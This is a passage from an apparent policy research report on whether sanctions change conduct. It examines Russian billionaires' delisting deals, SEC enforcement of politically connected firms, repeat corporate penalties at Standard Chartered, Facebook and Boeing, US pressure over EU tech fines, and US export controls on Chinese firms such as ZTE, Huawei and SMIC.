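The war brought opportunities for owners who stayed close to the government. Foreign companies leaving Russia needed official approval to sell and had to accept a steep discount. The Kennan Institute's *To Leave or Not to Leave* (2026) describes how business figures close to the Kremlin bought many of these assets, often with loans from sanctioned state banks. One of them, Alexei Sagal, used about $1 billion of such loans to buy the Russian operations of Heineken, Unilever and the packaging company Ball. Russia had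 a record 155 dollar billionaires in 2025.

These figures show that loyalty to the Kremlin could be very profitable while sanctions were in force, so billionaires had more to lose by being disloyal. They don't show that sanctions drove anyone towards the Kremlin, because the billionaires include people whom no Western government had sanctioned, and some of them would have bought cheap assets anyway.

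Some owners spoke in favour of peace but stayed in business in Russia. Oleg Deripaska, the metals magnate, called for peace talks in February 2022, when he was already under US sanctions, and Britain sanctioned him the following month. Fridman told his staff early on that war could never be the answer, but he did not attack Putin. Britain sanctioned him too, and in October 2023 he moved back to Moscow.

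### Coming off a list

Chaitkin's research on earlier episodes suggests that sanctions typically succeed when they lead to some form of agreement with the target. The finding is partly circular, since a target that signs an agreement has usually conceded something. But it fits the theory that sanctions influence conduct only while the target believes that behaving better will end them.

The clearest example among Russian business figures is the settlement over En+, a holding company that controlled the aluminium producer Rusal. In April 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned Deripaska, En+, Rusal and several of his other companies. Aluminium prices jumped, and the Treasury repeatedly extended the deadline for customers to stop dealing with the companies. Within weeks of imposing the sanctions, it also said that relief would require Deripaska to give up control.

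Under an agreement with the US Treasury, Oleg Deripaska reduced his holding in En+ from about 70 per cent to about 45 per cent and could vote no more than 35 per cent of the shares. Independent directors took a majority on the board, and the company had to report to the Treasury on its compliance. In January 2019 the Treasury removed En+, Rusal and a related power company from its sanctions list.

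Deripaska himself remained under sanctions and was barred from taking cash for the shares he gave up, but he was still the largest shareholder. His former wife and a foundation he had created also held shares. A block of his former shares went to VTB, a Russian state bank under US financial sanctions. Many members of Congress thought the terms too generous, and a resolution to keep the sanctions in place passed the House of Representatives but fell three votes short in the Senate.

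Whether this was a success depends on which conduct is counted. The agreement changed who controlled a major company, and outsiders could verify the change. But the Treasury had sanctioned Deripaska partly for acting on behalf of a senior Russian official, and the agreement did not require him to change his relations with the government. It also did not lift sanctions on GAZ, another of his companies, which makes trucks that the Russian army uses. The Kennan Institute reports that when the German company Schaeffler later sold its Russian car parts business, the buyer's director came from the legal team of another Deripaska company. Within weeks the new owner announced plans to resume supplying GAZ.

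After 2022, Britain and the European Union removed a few people who had broken with Russia or left the position for which they had been listed:

| Person | What he gave up | What he kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oleg Tinkov | His bank shares and Russian citizenship | A reduced fortune outside Russia | Britain removed him in July 2023 |
| Arkady Volozh, co-founder of the internet company Yandex | His post as chief executive | An international technology business | The EU removed him in March 2024 |
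| Alexander Shulgin, head of the online retailer Ozon | His post | His freedom to work elsewhere | The EU removed him in September 2023, after a court ruling |
| Mikhail Fridman | Control of his investments in the West | Wealth and connections in Russia | A court annulled his first EU listings in April 2024, but later ones kept him on the list |

Volozh called the invasion "barbaric" in August 2023, 14 months after the EU had listed him. Yandex's Dutch parent agreed to sell its Russian business the following February. Volozh went on to run the remaining company, now called Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI. He lost his position in Russia but kept enough money, staff and expertise to build another abroad.

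Shulgin's removal had less to do with his opinions. The EU had listed him as a leading businessperson, and the court found that the EU had not shown he still was one after resigning, so giving up the source of his standing was enough to get him off the list. Winning in court does not always get a person off the list, as Fridman's case shows, because the EU can list them again on different grounds.

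A clear way off the list probably mattered most for En+. The Treasury named a condition that Deripaska could meet without opposing the Russian government, and the company would have struggled to survive without foreign customers. The US settled with the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in the same year, also in return for changes it could monitor. Tinkov condemned the war even though Britain had not publicly promised to delist him, so the hope of delisting may have had little influence on his decision. Volozh had more reason to expect a reward, since he spoke out after Britain had delisted Tinkov.

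All three men had lives or businesses outside Russia, which made it easier to break with the country. Yuri Milner, a technology investor, and Nikolay Storonsky, a founder of the financial company Revolut, were in a similar position and gave up their Russian citizenship in 2022, although neither Britain nor the EU had sanctioned them.

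## Enforcement records of large and politically connected companies

Large companies in democracies mostly face sanctions from their own regulators, and they can legally spend money on the politicians who oversee those regulators. In the extended formula, this spending could lower the chance that a regulator detects an offence or the chance that it then applies the full penalty.

### Whether connected companies get lighter treatment

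The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the accounts of companies listed in the United States, and Congress sets its budget. Correia (2014) found in *Political connections and SEC enforcement* that companies with long-term political connections through campaign contributions and lobbying were less likely than others to face SEC enforcement, and received lower penalties when they did. Contributions reduced enforcement more when they went to politicians in a strong position to put pressure on the SEC.

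According to the International Business Times, Correia examined more than 7,300 cases between 1996 and 2006 in which a company corrected its published accounts. Giving $1 million more over five years through a political action committee, a fund for campaign donations, halved a company's probability of prosecution. Companies also gained more from lobbyists who had once worked at the SEC.

Connected companies might face less enforcement because they break fewer rules. Correia's sample partly deals with this, since every company in it had corrected its accounts. But a correction can follow either fraud or an honest mistake. If connected companies' corrections more often follow honest mistakes, perhaps because they can afford better accountants, the SEC would have good reason to leave them alone.

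*Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Yu and Yu, 2008) covers only companies with strong evidence of fraud against them. Its 205 cases came to light between 1998 and 2004, at companies with at least $750 million in assets, and led to lawsuits that settled for at least $2.5 million.

| | Companies that lobbied | Companies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before detection | 711 days | 594 days |
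| Share of frauds that regulators detected first | 12% | 19% |

The 117-day difference is of borderline statistical significance, but it grows to about 300 days when Yu and Yu compare companies of similar size in the same industry. Lobbying made no significant difference to detection by journalists, employees or anyone else outside government, as one would expect if lobbying works by influencing officials. However, regulators were the first to detect only 34 of the 205 frauds, so the figures in the second row are based on few cases.

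Yu and Yu could observe only detected frauds, so if lobbying helped some companies escape detection for good, its true effect is larger than they estimate. They calculate that a 90-day delay in detection was worth $36.5 million to a typical fraudulent company that spent $2 million a year on lobbying. Managers also gained. During the fraud, insiders at companies that lobbied sold about four times as many of their shares as insiders at companies that did not.

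In *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, Steel examined nearly two decades of SEC investigations and found that politically active companies raised their lobbying spending by about 32 per cent when they came under investigation. About half of the investigations involved companies that lobbied, more than double the share of all companies that lobby. This makes Correia's finding harder to dismiss, because if companies in trouble spend more on politics, connected companies should appear in enforcement records more often than others, yet she found that they appear less often.

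Heese, Khan and Ramanna offer a more innocent explanation in *Is the SEC captured?* (2017). They think the SEC may treat political connections as a warning sign and get problems fixed early, which would leave fewer to punish. They studied the letters the SEC sends to companies when it has questions about their accounts. Companies that made political contributions had a 38.5 per cent chance of receiving a letter in a given year, compared with 33.7 per cent for similar companies that made none. The SEC also raised more issues with connected companies and assigned more senior staff to them.

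Early correction could account for some of the missing enforcement actions, but it doesn't easily explain why connected companies receive lower penalties once the SEC acts. Political pressure could affect enforcement without affecting the SEC's comment letters, because separate divisions handle the two, and the politically appointed commissioners vote on enforcement cases but have no direct say over the letters. Heese and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that it would not explain why connected companies receive more letters.

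Officials may also spare a company because others depend on it, even if it has not lobbied them. This is another reason the threat of sanctions may not be credible. According to the International Business Times, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that large banks had become difficult to prosecute when a criminal charge would damage the economy. He later said that no company was above the law.

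### Whether punished companies offend again

The US Justice Department settles most large corporate cases instead of taking them to trial. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, it files a charge but drops it if the company pays and meets certain conditions. Under a non-prosecution agreement, it files no charge.

Monaco (2021), in *Speech by Deputy Attorney General Monaco on Corporate Criminal Enforcement*, reported that 10 to 20 per cent of recent significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the US Department of Justice before. She asked whether repeated agreements teach companies to treat fines as a cost of doing business.

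Her figure is a share of settlements, not the rate at which punished companies offend again. Suppose the department reaches 100 settlements in a year, and 15 are with companies that have settled before. Those 15 would be 1 per cent of all previously settled companies if there were 1,500 of them, but 15 per cent if there were 100. Even the correct rate would not show whether settling changed conduct without a comparison with similar companies that had never settled. A company's second case may also concern a different offence, or conduct from before the first settlement.

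In 2021 US Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco told prosecutors to consider a company's whole record of misconduct. A 2022 policy gave less weight to criminal settlements more than ten years old and civil ones more than five years old. The policy also "generally disfavored" giving the same company successive non-prosecution or deferred prosecution agreements, according to a summary by the law firm Covington (2022).

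Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found 265 eligible studies for their review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, which covers laws, inspections and punishments aimed at companies and their managers. Punishment tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and some measures were followed by more offending. The strongest effects tended to come from the least rigorous studies.

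Most of the same researchers published a second review two years later. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, combined 80 estimates from 58 studies:

| Measure | Effect on offending by companies |
|---|---|
| Laws alone | No significant effect |
| Punishment alone | No significant effect |
| Regulatory policy alone, such as inspections | Significant reduction, but not in every kind of study |
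| Several measures together | Consistent, significant reduction |

The researchers suggest that regular inspections work best with some education or cooperation, and compare this combination to Braithwaite's responsive regulation. The result fits the pyramid of sanctions, but because the study examined several measures at once, it cannot show which ones mattered or whether their order mattered.

The two reviews differ on regulation. In the earlier one, regulatory policy had a consistent effect on individuals but not on companies. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades reviews of evidence, has high confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in the one by Schell-Busey and colleagues. Neither review separates companies with unusual standing from the rest, and some studies in the earlier review asked people what they would do instead of recording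 what they did. The lack of a significant effect for punishment alone may mean that it does little, or that the studies were too few and too different to detect its effect.

### Three companies with repeated penalties

Standard Chartered, Facebook and Boeing each faced enforcement action again after an earlier settlement, and all three stayed in business. The table compares each penalty with the company's revenue in the previous year.

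| Company and year | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered, 2012 | $667 million | 4% |
| Standard Chartered, 2014 | $300 million | 2% |
| Standard Chartered, 2019 | $1.1 billion | 7% |
| Facebook, 2012 | No fine | 0% |
| Facebook, 2019 | $5 billion | 9% |
| Boeing, 2021 | $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million criminal penalty | 4%, or 0.4% for the criminal penalty |
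| Boeing, 2025 | $1.1 billion, including a $243.6 million fine | 2%, or 0.4% for the fine |

#### Standard Chartered

In August 2012 New York's financial regulator accused Standard Chartered, a British bank, of hiding about $250 billion of transactions for Iranian clients, and threatened to revoke its New York licence. Without the licence the bank would have struggled to process dollar payments. The bank insisted that less than $14 million of the payments broke the rules, but it settled with the regulator within nine days for $340 million. That December it paid other US authorities a further $327 million and signed a deferred prosecution agreement.

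The bank kept its licence, and its chief executive, Peter Sands, stayed until 2015. In March 2013 its chairman, John Peace, told reporters that the bank had not wilfully avoided sanctions. This contradicted the bank's admissions in the settlement, and he had to retract the statement.

New York had also placed a monitor inside the bank. In 2014 the monitor found that the bank's software was failing to flag suspicious payments. The regulator fined the bank another $300 million and suspended dollar clearing for some of its high-risk clients in Hong Kong. US prosecutors extended their agreement with the bank several times, and in 2019 it paid US and British authorities $1.1 billion over further sanctions violations and weak controls on money laundering. Bill Winters, who had succeeded Sands, remained chief executive. The prosecution agreement expired in 2021.

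Most of the conduct penalised in 2019 took place before the 2012 settlement, so the later penalties were mostly not for repeat offending. The Justice Department's 2019 case concerned transactions from 2007 to 2011. The US Treasury's case included payments up to 2014, so some violations did continue after the settlement. The monitor's findings are better evidence than the penalties that the bank was slow to repair its controls. They also suggest why a company under close supervision can receive more penalties than one that nobody inspects.

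#### Facebook

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. Its 2012 order required Facebook to run a privacy programme, get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings, and hire an independent assessor to report every two years for 20 years. The order imposed no fine.

The assessments did not prevent the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million users through a personality quiz. In its assessment for 2015 to 2017, the accounting firm PwC had concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively.

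In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the order. It alleged, among other things, that Facebook had misled users about how much they could limit apps' access to their data, and had used phone numbers given for security to target ads. This is a clearer case of repetition than Standard Chartered's, because the alleged conduct concerned the same subject as the order and took place while it was in force.

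Facebook's fine was a record for a privacy case, but the company's annual revenue had grown from $5 billion in 2012 to almost $56 billion in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg remained chief executive and chairman, and still controlled a majority of shareholder votes. The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. The dissenting commissioners objected that it released executives from liability and left the company's business model largely unchanged.

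A new 20-year order created a privacy committee of independent directors and required Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally. The company, now called Meta, says it has since spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme. The spending is evidence of effort, but it doesn't show that the company's conduct improved. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had violated the new order too, and proposed to bar it from profiting from data on users under 18. Meta denied the allegations.

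#### Boeing

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, accusing it of misleading the Federal Aviation Administration about a flight-control system on its 737 Max aircraft. Two of the planes had crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Under the department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms.

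Most of the $2.5 billion Boeing had to pay over the 737 Max was compensation, though press reports described the whole sum as a penalty. According to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021), $1.77 billion went to airlines and $500 million to a fund for victims' families.

Boeing had dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in 2019, before the agreement. His successor, David Calhoun, told employees that the misconduct did not reflect the company's culture, according to Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge related to*. Boeing had to meet prosecutors every quarter and report to them every year. But the Justice Department did not require an independent monitor, PubKGroup explains, because it attributed the deception to particular individuals.

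On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement was due to expire, a panel covering an unused exit came off a 737 Max in flight. In May the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement. Reason's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), written by the lawyer for families of people killed in the earlier 737 Max crashes, treats the accident as proof that Boeing had not kept its safety promises. But the accident was a manufacturing failure, and the original charge was for deceiving the FAA. The accident shows that serious safety problems persisted, but it does not show that Boeing deceived the FAA again.

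Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. After Donald Trump returned to office, the Justice Department gave up its demand for a guilty plea, and in May 2025 it announced a deal to drop the charge (Fortune, 2025). Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the terms as $444.5 million for families, $455 million for compliance and safety, and a new $243.6 million fine. The 2022 policy had discouraged successive agreements of this kind.

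O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, although he thought the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability". He said the law did not let him block it merely because he disagreed. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, so the deal may have had reasons other than leniency towards an influential company. A Delaware court also dismissed a shareholders' suit against Boeing's directors and officers over the failures that led to the 2024 accident, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

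The FAA had more leverage over Boeing than the prosecutors did, because Boeing cannot sell aircraft without its approval. After the accident, the FAA limited production of the 737 Max to 38 a month, and it did not raise the limit until October 2025, after reviewing the production lines. In September 2025, Newsmax reports, the agency proposed a fine of $3.1 million, about 25 minutes of Boeing's revenue, for safety violations that included interfering with the independence of safety officials. The production limit gave Boeing a continuing reason to improve, because the company could not increase output until the FAA was satisfied.

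### Whether large companies only look like repeat offenders

A company with more staff and more contracts has more chances to break a rule. Suppose that each division of a company has a 1 per cent chance a year of committing an offence that regulators detect. A company with 5 divisions has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one such offence in a year. For a company with 200 divisions, the chance is

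1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

although its divisions behave no worse. If a sanction then halves the risk in every division, the large company still has a 63 per cent chance of offending in any year. It will look incorrigible even though the sanction prevented half of its offences.

Regulators also watch large companies more closely. US law requires the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, but Heese and colleagues note that the agency aims to review the largest ones annually. Closer scrutiny uncovers more violations, as a monitor did at Standard Chartered.

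The objection therefore applies strongly to any simple count of repeat offenders, including the Justice Department's figure of 10 to 20 per cent. But size can also hide offences if large companies have better lawyers and lobbyists, and Yu and Yu's results suggest that lobbying delays detection, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain. A fair test would use difference-in-differences to compare offences per employee or per transaction, with equally intense inspection throughout. Fisman and Wang's count of workplace deaths per 1,000 employees came closer to this.

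A company's size is a weaker explanation for repeated violations when they involve its core business. Facebook's alleged violations concerned how it collected and used data across its main product, not isolated conduct in one of many divisions. Prosecutors found that Boeing had not met the obligations it accepted to avoid trial. Neither case shows what the company would have done without its first settlement, which may have prevented worse conduct.

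### American pressure over European fines

A company penalized by a foreign authority can ask its home government to intervene. The United States has openly intervened for its technology companies in Europe. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations that he considered unfair to American companies.

In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law regulating the largest online platforms. The White House called the fines "economic extortion". Each fine was about 0.15 per cent of the company's annual revenue, although the law allows up to 10 per cent.

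The law was new and the violations had not lasted long, which are ordinary reasons for leniency, so the low fines don't necessarily show that the pressure worked. The timing of Google's penalty is more suggestive. In September 2025, according to press reports, the Commission delayed a fine over Google's advertising business after its own trade commissioner raised concerns. A few days later it announced the fine of €2.95 billion, about 1 per cent of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response.

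In November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under a separate law on online content. The US trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies and named several, and the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the digital rules. In January 2026 the Commission nevertheless opened a new investigation of X over its chatbot, Grok.

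The US government shielded companies differently from Russia, by trying to make the fines too expensive for the EU to impose rather than by repaying them. In the extended formula, this lowers s, the chance that a detected offence leads to a penalty that stays in force. Such a threat costs the US treasury nothing, though American importers pay more if the government carries it out.

Apple and Meta changed their conduct despite the pressure. In June 2025, Apple relaxed its limits on how app developers can direct customers to offers outside its App Store, just before the Commission could have begun imposing daily penalties. Meta agreed to offer European users a choice of less personalised advertising from January 2026. Both companies contested the decisions against them in court, and Apple replaced some of its old restrictions with new fees. A fine of 0.15 per cent of revenue is unlikely to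 explain these changes, whereas the daily penalties could have reached 5 per cent of average daily worldwide revenue and would have continued until the companies complied.

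## Chinese technology companies under United States export restrictions

The European Commission could order Apple and Meta to change their services because both wanted to keep their European customers. Many Chinese technology companies have few American customers to lose, so the US government pressures their suppliers instead. ZTE, Huawei and SMIC all faced restrictions on American technology between 2018 and 2020, with very different results.

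### ZTE

ZTE makes telecommunications equipment, and its controlling shareholder is partly owned by state-owned companies. BIS added ZTE to the Entity List in March 2016 for sending American equipment to Iran, but issued temporary licences that let its suppliers keep selling to it. BIS removed ZTE from the list a year later, when the company settled the case.

TRT World's *US fines China's ZTE $1.2B for violating Iran, DPRK sanctions* reports that ZTE shipped $32 million of US network equipment to Iran and made 283 shipments of phones to North Korea, with its top management's full knowledge. ZTE agreed to plead guilty to three charges and pay $892 million. The authorities suspended a further $300 million penalty and a seven-year denial order. A denial order is stricter than a listing because it forbids anyone to supply the company with goods covered by US export rules.

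ZTE had also promised to discipline the employees responsible. It gave them bonuses instead, according to the law firm Akin Gump. In April 2018 BIS activated the denial order, and in early May ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. On 13 May President Trump said he was working with President Xi to get the company back into business, against the advice of US law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018).

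Under a new settlement in June, ZTE paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke the agreement. It had to replace its directors and senior management and work for ten years under a compliance team chosen by BIS. BIS also imposed a new ten-year denial order but suspended it, with the option of activating it after another violation. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018).

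The restrictions did heavy but temporary damage to ZTE. Its revenue fell by about a fifth in 2018 and it lost 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), but it made a profit again the next year. Its capacity collapsed within weeks and recovered once American parts were available. Two Chinese state banks had offered credit lines worth more than $10 billion, but credit could not replace the missing parts.

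ZTE's conduct is harder to judge. No public evidence has emerged that it resumed the shipments to Iran, which the inspectors inside the company made riskier. In 2022 a US judge let its probation end, though he held it responsible for a former manager's visa fraud. ZTE has since had smaller disputes with regulators. *FCC Wants To Fine Covered Chinese Cos. $188K* (Dreid, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Federal Communications Commission proposed fining ZTE and another Chinese company more than $180,000 for not disclosing all their corporate identities.

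The ZTE case fits the theory that a threat to an actor's ability to operate matters more than a fine. ZTE paid $892 million and still broke the settlement, but a few weeks without suppliers made it accept new leadership and outside monitors. The case also illustrates the credibility problem, because the US president shielded the company from most of the penalty his own government had imposed.

### Huawei

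In May 2019 BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the US, citing Huawei's alleged evasion of US sanctions on Iran. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) describes how losing Google's services on its phones led Huawei to develop its own operating system. In 2020 BIS extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made with American technology. This cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that had made its most advanced chips.

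Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand to a group that included companies owned by the Shenzhen city government. By 2025 revenue had recovered to about 880 billion yuan.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, report that Huawei's research spending also rose, from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022. Growth slowed from about 19 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018 to about 12 per cent a year over the next four years, although the increase is sometimes taken as a sign that the listing spurred the company on.

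Huawei lost capacity and then regained part of it from domestic suppliers. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, and it now sells its own Ascend chips for AI. A senior BIS official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, its CloudMatrix system, with 384 chips, had about 1.7 times the computing power of a 72-chip Nvidia system but used almost four times as much electricity, or more than twice as much per calculation.

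Foreign suppliers contributed to the recovery. TSMC had made many of the components in Huawei's AI chips for another Chinese customer, apparently without knowing where they would go. Other foreign suppliers also kept selling. Between September 2020 and September 2024, the German company Bosch sold Huawei more than $72 million worth of sensors and phone software without licences, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Huawei kostar Bosch 350 miljoner kronor*. Bosch reported itself and agreed to pay $36 million. It became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy (Jarvis, 2026, *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*).

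On 24 November 2026 a federal jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of violating US sanctions on Iran, lying to banks, money laundering and stealing trade secrets (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations*, 2026). The Iranian business at the centre of the case predates the listing, so the verdict doesn't show how Huawei behaved after it was listed. Huawei had kept its standing, and Jeyaretnam (*China's Huawei Convicted in U.S. Over Bank Fraud, Iran Ties*, 2026) still describes it as the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment.

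### SMIC

SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker, and state funds own large stakes in it and its factories. BIS listed it in December 2020 over alleged links to the Chinese military, which SMIC denies. BIS applied a presumption of denial only to equipment needed specifically to make chips of the 10-nanometre generation or smaller (a smaller number means a more advanced chip), and considered other licence applications case by case.

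SMIC's revenue rose from $3.9 billion in 2020 to $9.3 billion in 2025, mostly from older types of chips. State investors had put more than $2 billion into its advanced factory in Shanghai before the listing, and the Shenzhen and Shanghai authorities partnered with SMIC on new factories afterwards.

SMIC has made advanced chips despite the listing. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found SMIC's 7-nanometre chips on the market in 2022 and a more advanced generation in a Huawei phone in 2025. But SMIC could not buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns in one step, so it prints them in several steps with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for comparable chips and that its share of usable chips was less than a third of TSMC's.

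SMIC's sales are therefore a poor measure of its capacity to make the most advanced chips. Its advanced production has also relied on foreign machines, some bought before the restrictions and some under licence. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay a $252 million penalty for exporting equipment to a listed company, widely reported to be SMIC. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 calls this the statutory maximum. Since the maximum is twice the value of the transactions, the shipments were worth about $126 million.

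### What happened to other listed firms

These companies are too large and unusual to represent the more than 1,000 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. Economists have therefore compared larger groups of listed firms with similar firms that BIS did not list. BIS chooses firms because they are technologically important, so the results depend heavily on how the researchers choose the comparison group.

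*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) covers 149 listed firms between 2012 and 2024. The researchers compared each year's newly listed firms with firms that were not on the list at the time, giving more weight to those that had resembled the listed firms beforehand. As a check, they also paired each listed firm with a randomly drawn firm from the same industry, with similar firms more likely to be drawn. They repeated the draw many times.

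Cao and colleagues measured patents instead of accounts. They compared firms that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector, weighted to match the listed firms' past patenting. Hayakawa and Yang used companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022. They matched each sanctioned company to an unsanctioned one that had seemed equally likely to be sanctioned, based on its productivity, capital per worker, state ownership and earlier subsidies. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, by Hu and colleagues, also covers publicly traded companies, but Hayakawa and Yang criticise it for not correcting for how BIS selects its targets.

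| Study | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | Revenue down 58%, staff down 33%, assets down 36% |
| Cao and colleagues | Patent applications down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Research spending unchanged, assets down about 6%, subsidies up about 23% |
| Hu and colleagues | Research intensity up 16.58% in the following year |

The fall in revenue is surprisingly large, since the restrictions limit what a firm can buy rather than what it can sell. Albertson and colleagues suggest that products may have become worse without American parts, that customers may have seen listed firms as risky, or that firms may have been unable to fill their orders. They found no significant effect on profit or the solvency ratio, a measure of financial health. But they included only firms with at least three years of accounts after the listing,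 which leaves out any that quickly failed.

Their results also describe fairly small companies, which averaged about 640 employees before the United States listed them, whereas Huawei has about 200,000. Hayakawa and Yang studied companies traded on the stock market, which probably had better access to money. They also counted every publicly traded company in a sanctioned group as sanctioned, although the licence requirement did not automatically extend to affiliates. Both differences could explain why they found much smaller falls. When they repeated the analysis with a method like that of Albertson and colleagues, even the fall in assets was no longer statistically significant.

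The studies of research spending conflict partly because some measure it as a share of assets. If a company spends 10 million yuan on research and its assets shrink from 100 million to 94 million, its research intensity rises by about 6 per cent without any extra research. Hayakawa and Yang think this explains the increases in earlier studies. But a fall in assets of this size would not account for all of the 16.58 per cent increase that Hu and colleagues found, and one of their estimates shows research spending itself rising. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* also finds increases in research spending and patent applications among listed companies from 2017 to 2022.

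These increases may be compatible with the fall in patents that Cao and colleagues found, which came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Among other firms, total patent applications rose after listing, so a study with few internationally connected firms could find an increase. Timing may also matter. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, by Yu, Wang and Zhang, used data from 2010 to 2017 and found that export controls reduced innovation at first but increased it in the long run.

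The evidence on subsidies suggests that the Chinese government shielded listed companies, as Russia's did after 2014, but Hayakawa and Yang found that the increase in subsidies lasted only for the year of listing. It went to companies whose licence applications faced a presumption of denial. Companies whose applications BIS considered case by case built up inventories instead, presumably in case the rules became stricter.

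Listings also affected firms that were not on the list. The shares of Chinese suppliers to listed companies rose by 3.48 per cent relative to the market around the time of listing, according to *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, presumably because investors expected them to replace American suppliers. If any comparison firms gained business this way, the estimated losses would be too large.

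### How tightly the list binds

For years BIS often granted licences to the suppliers of listed companies. In about five months from November 2020, it approved licences worth $61 billion for suppliers to Huawei and nearly $42 billion for suppliers to SMIC, according to documents released by Congress, although Huawei and SMIC did not necessarily buy that much.

BIS reports that it granted more than 2,100 licences for listed companies under President Biden, most of them for SMIC and Huawei. In the last three quarters of 2025 it granted 16 new ones, all for unusual situations such as closing operations in sanctioned countries. The earlier rate was about 390 every nine months, so approvals fell by about 96 per cent.

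BIS published these figures to contrast its record with the previous administration's, and it did not give the number of applications. Suppliers may have stopped applying once they expected a refusal. Licences usually last four years, so some older ones may still have been valid. Even so, a listed company could no longer count on getting American goods legally. The figures exclude sales to unlisted Chinese customers, such as sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips, and the illegal sales that still reached listed companies.

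The change also means that most of the studies above describe a weaker sanction than the present one. Hayakawa and Yang's data end in 2022, when licences were still fairly common. A company that withstood a listing then might not withstand one now, unless it has since found other suppliers.

### AI developers and suppliers on the list

SenseTime, which began in facial recognition, and iFlytek, which began in speech recognition, have been on the Entity List since October 2019. BIS accused them of helping to repress Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It added Inspur Group in March 2023 and, in March 2025, an Inspur subsidiary that is one of the world's largest makers of AI servers. It added Zhipu, which develops large language models, in January 2025. BIS accused Inspur and Zhipu of contributing to China's military modernisation.

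| Company | Revenue around the first listing | Later revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | 3.0 billion yuan (2019) | 3.8 billion yuan (2024) |
| iFlytek | 10.1 billion yuan (2019) | 23.3 billion yuan (2024) |
| Inspur's server subsidiary | 69.5 billion yuan (2022) | 114.8 billion yuan (2024) |
| Zhipu | 0.3 billion yuan (2024) | 0.7 billion yuan (2025) |

All four grew, but demand for AI was growing quickly too, so these figures do not show that the listings cost them nothing.

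SenseTime lost foreign investors as well as suppliers. In December 2021, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in the company, days before it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale and then raised about $740 million, much of it from Chinese state-backed funds. It has continued to lose money. It still releases large models, but in early 2026 developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot placed higher in international rankings.

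iFlytek has moved further towards domestic equipment. It trains its Spark language models on Huawei's chips, and it sells to schools, hospitals and government bodies. By its own account it won about 850 million yuan of tenders for large language models in 2024, more than any other company. These contracts support its business, but a public body might have chosen iFlytek anyway. Like SenseTime's, its models were not among the leaders internationally in early 2026.

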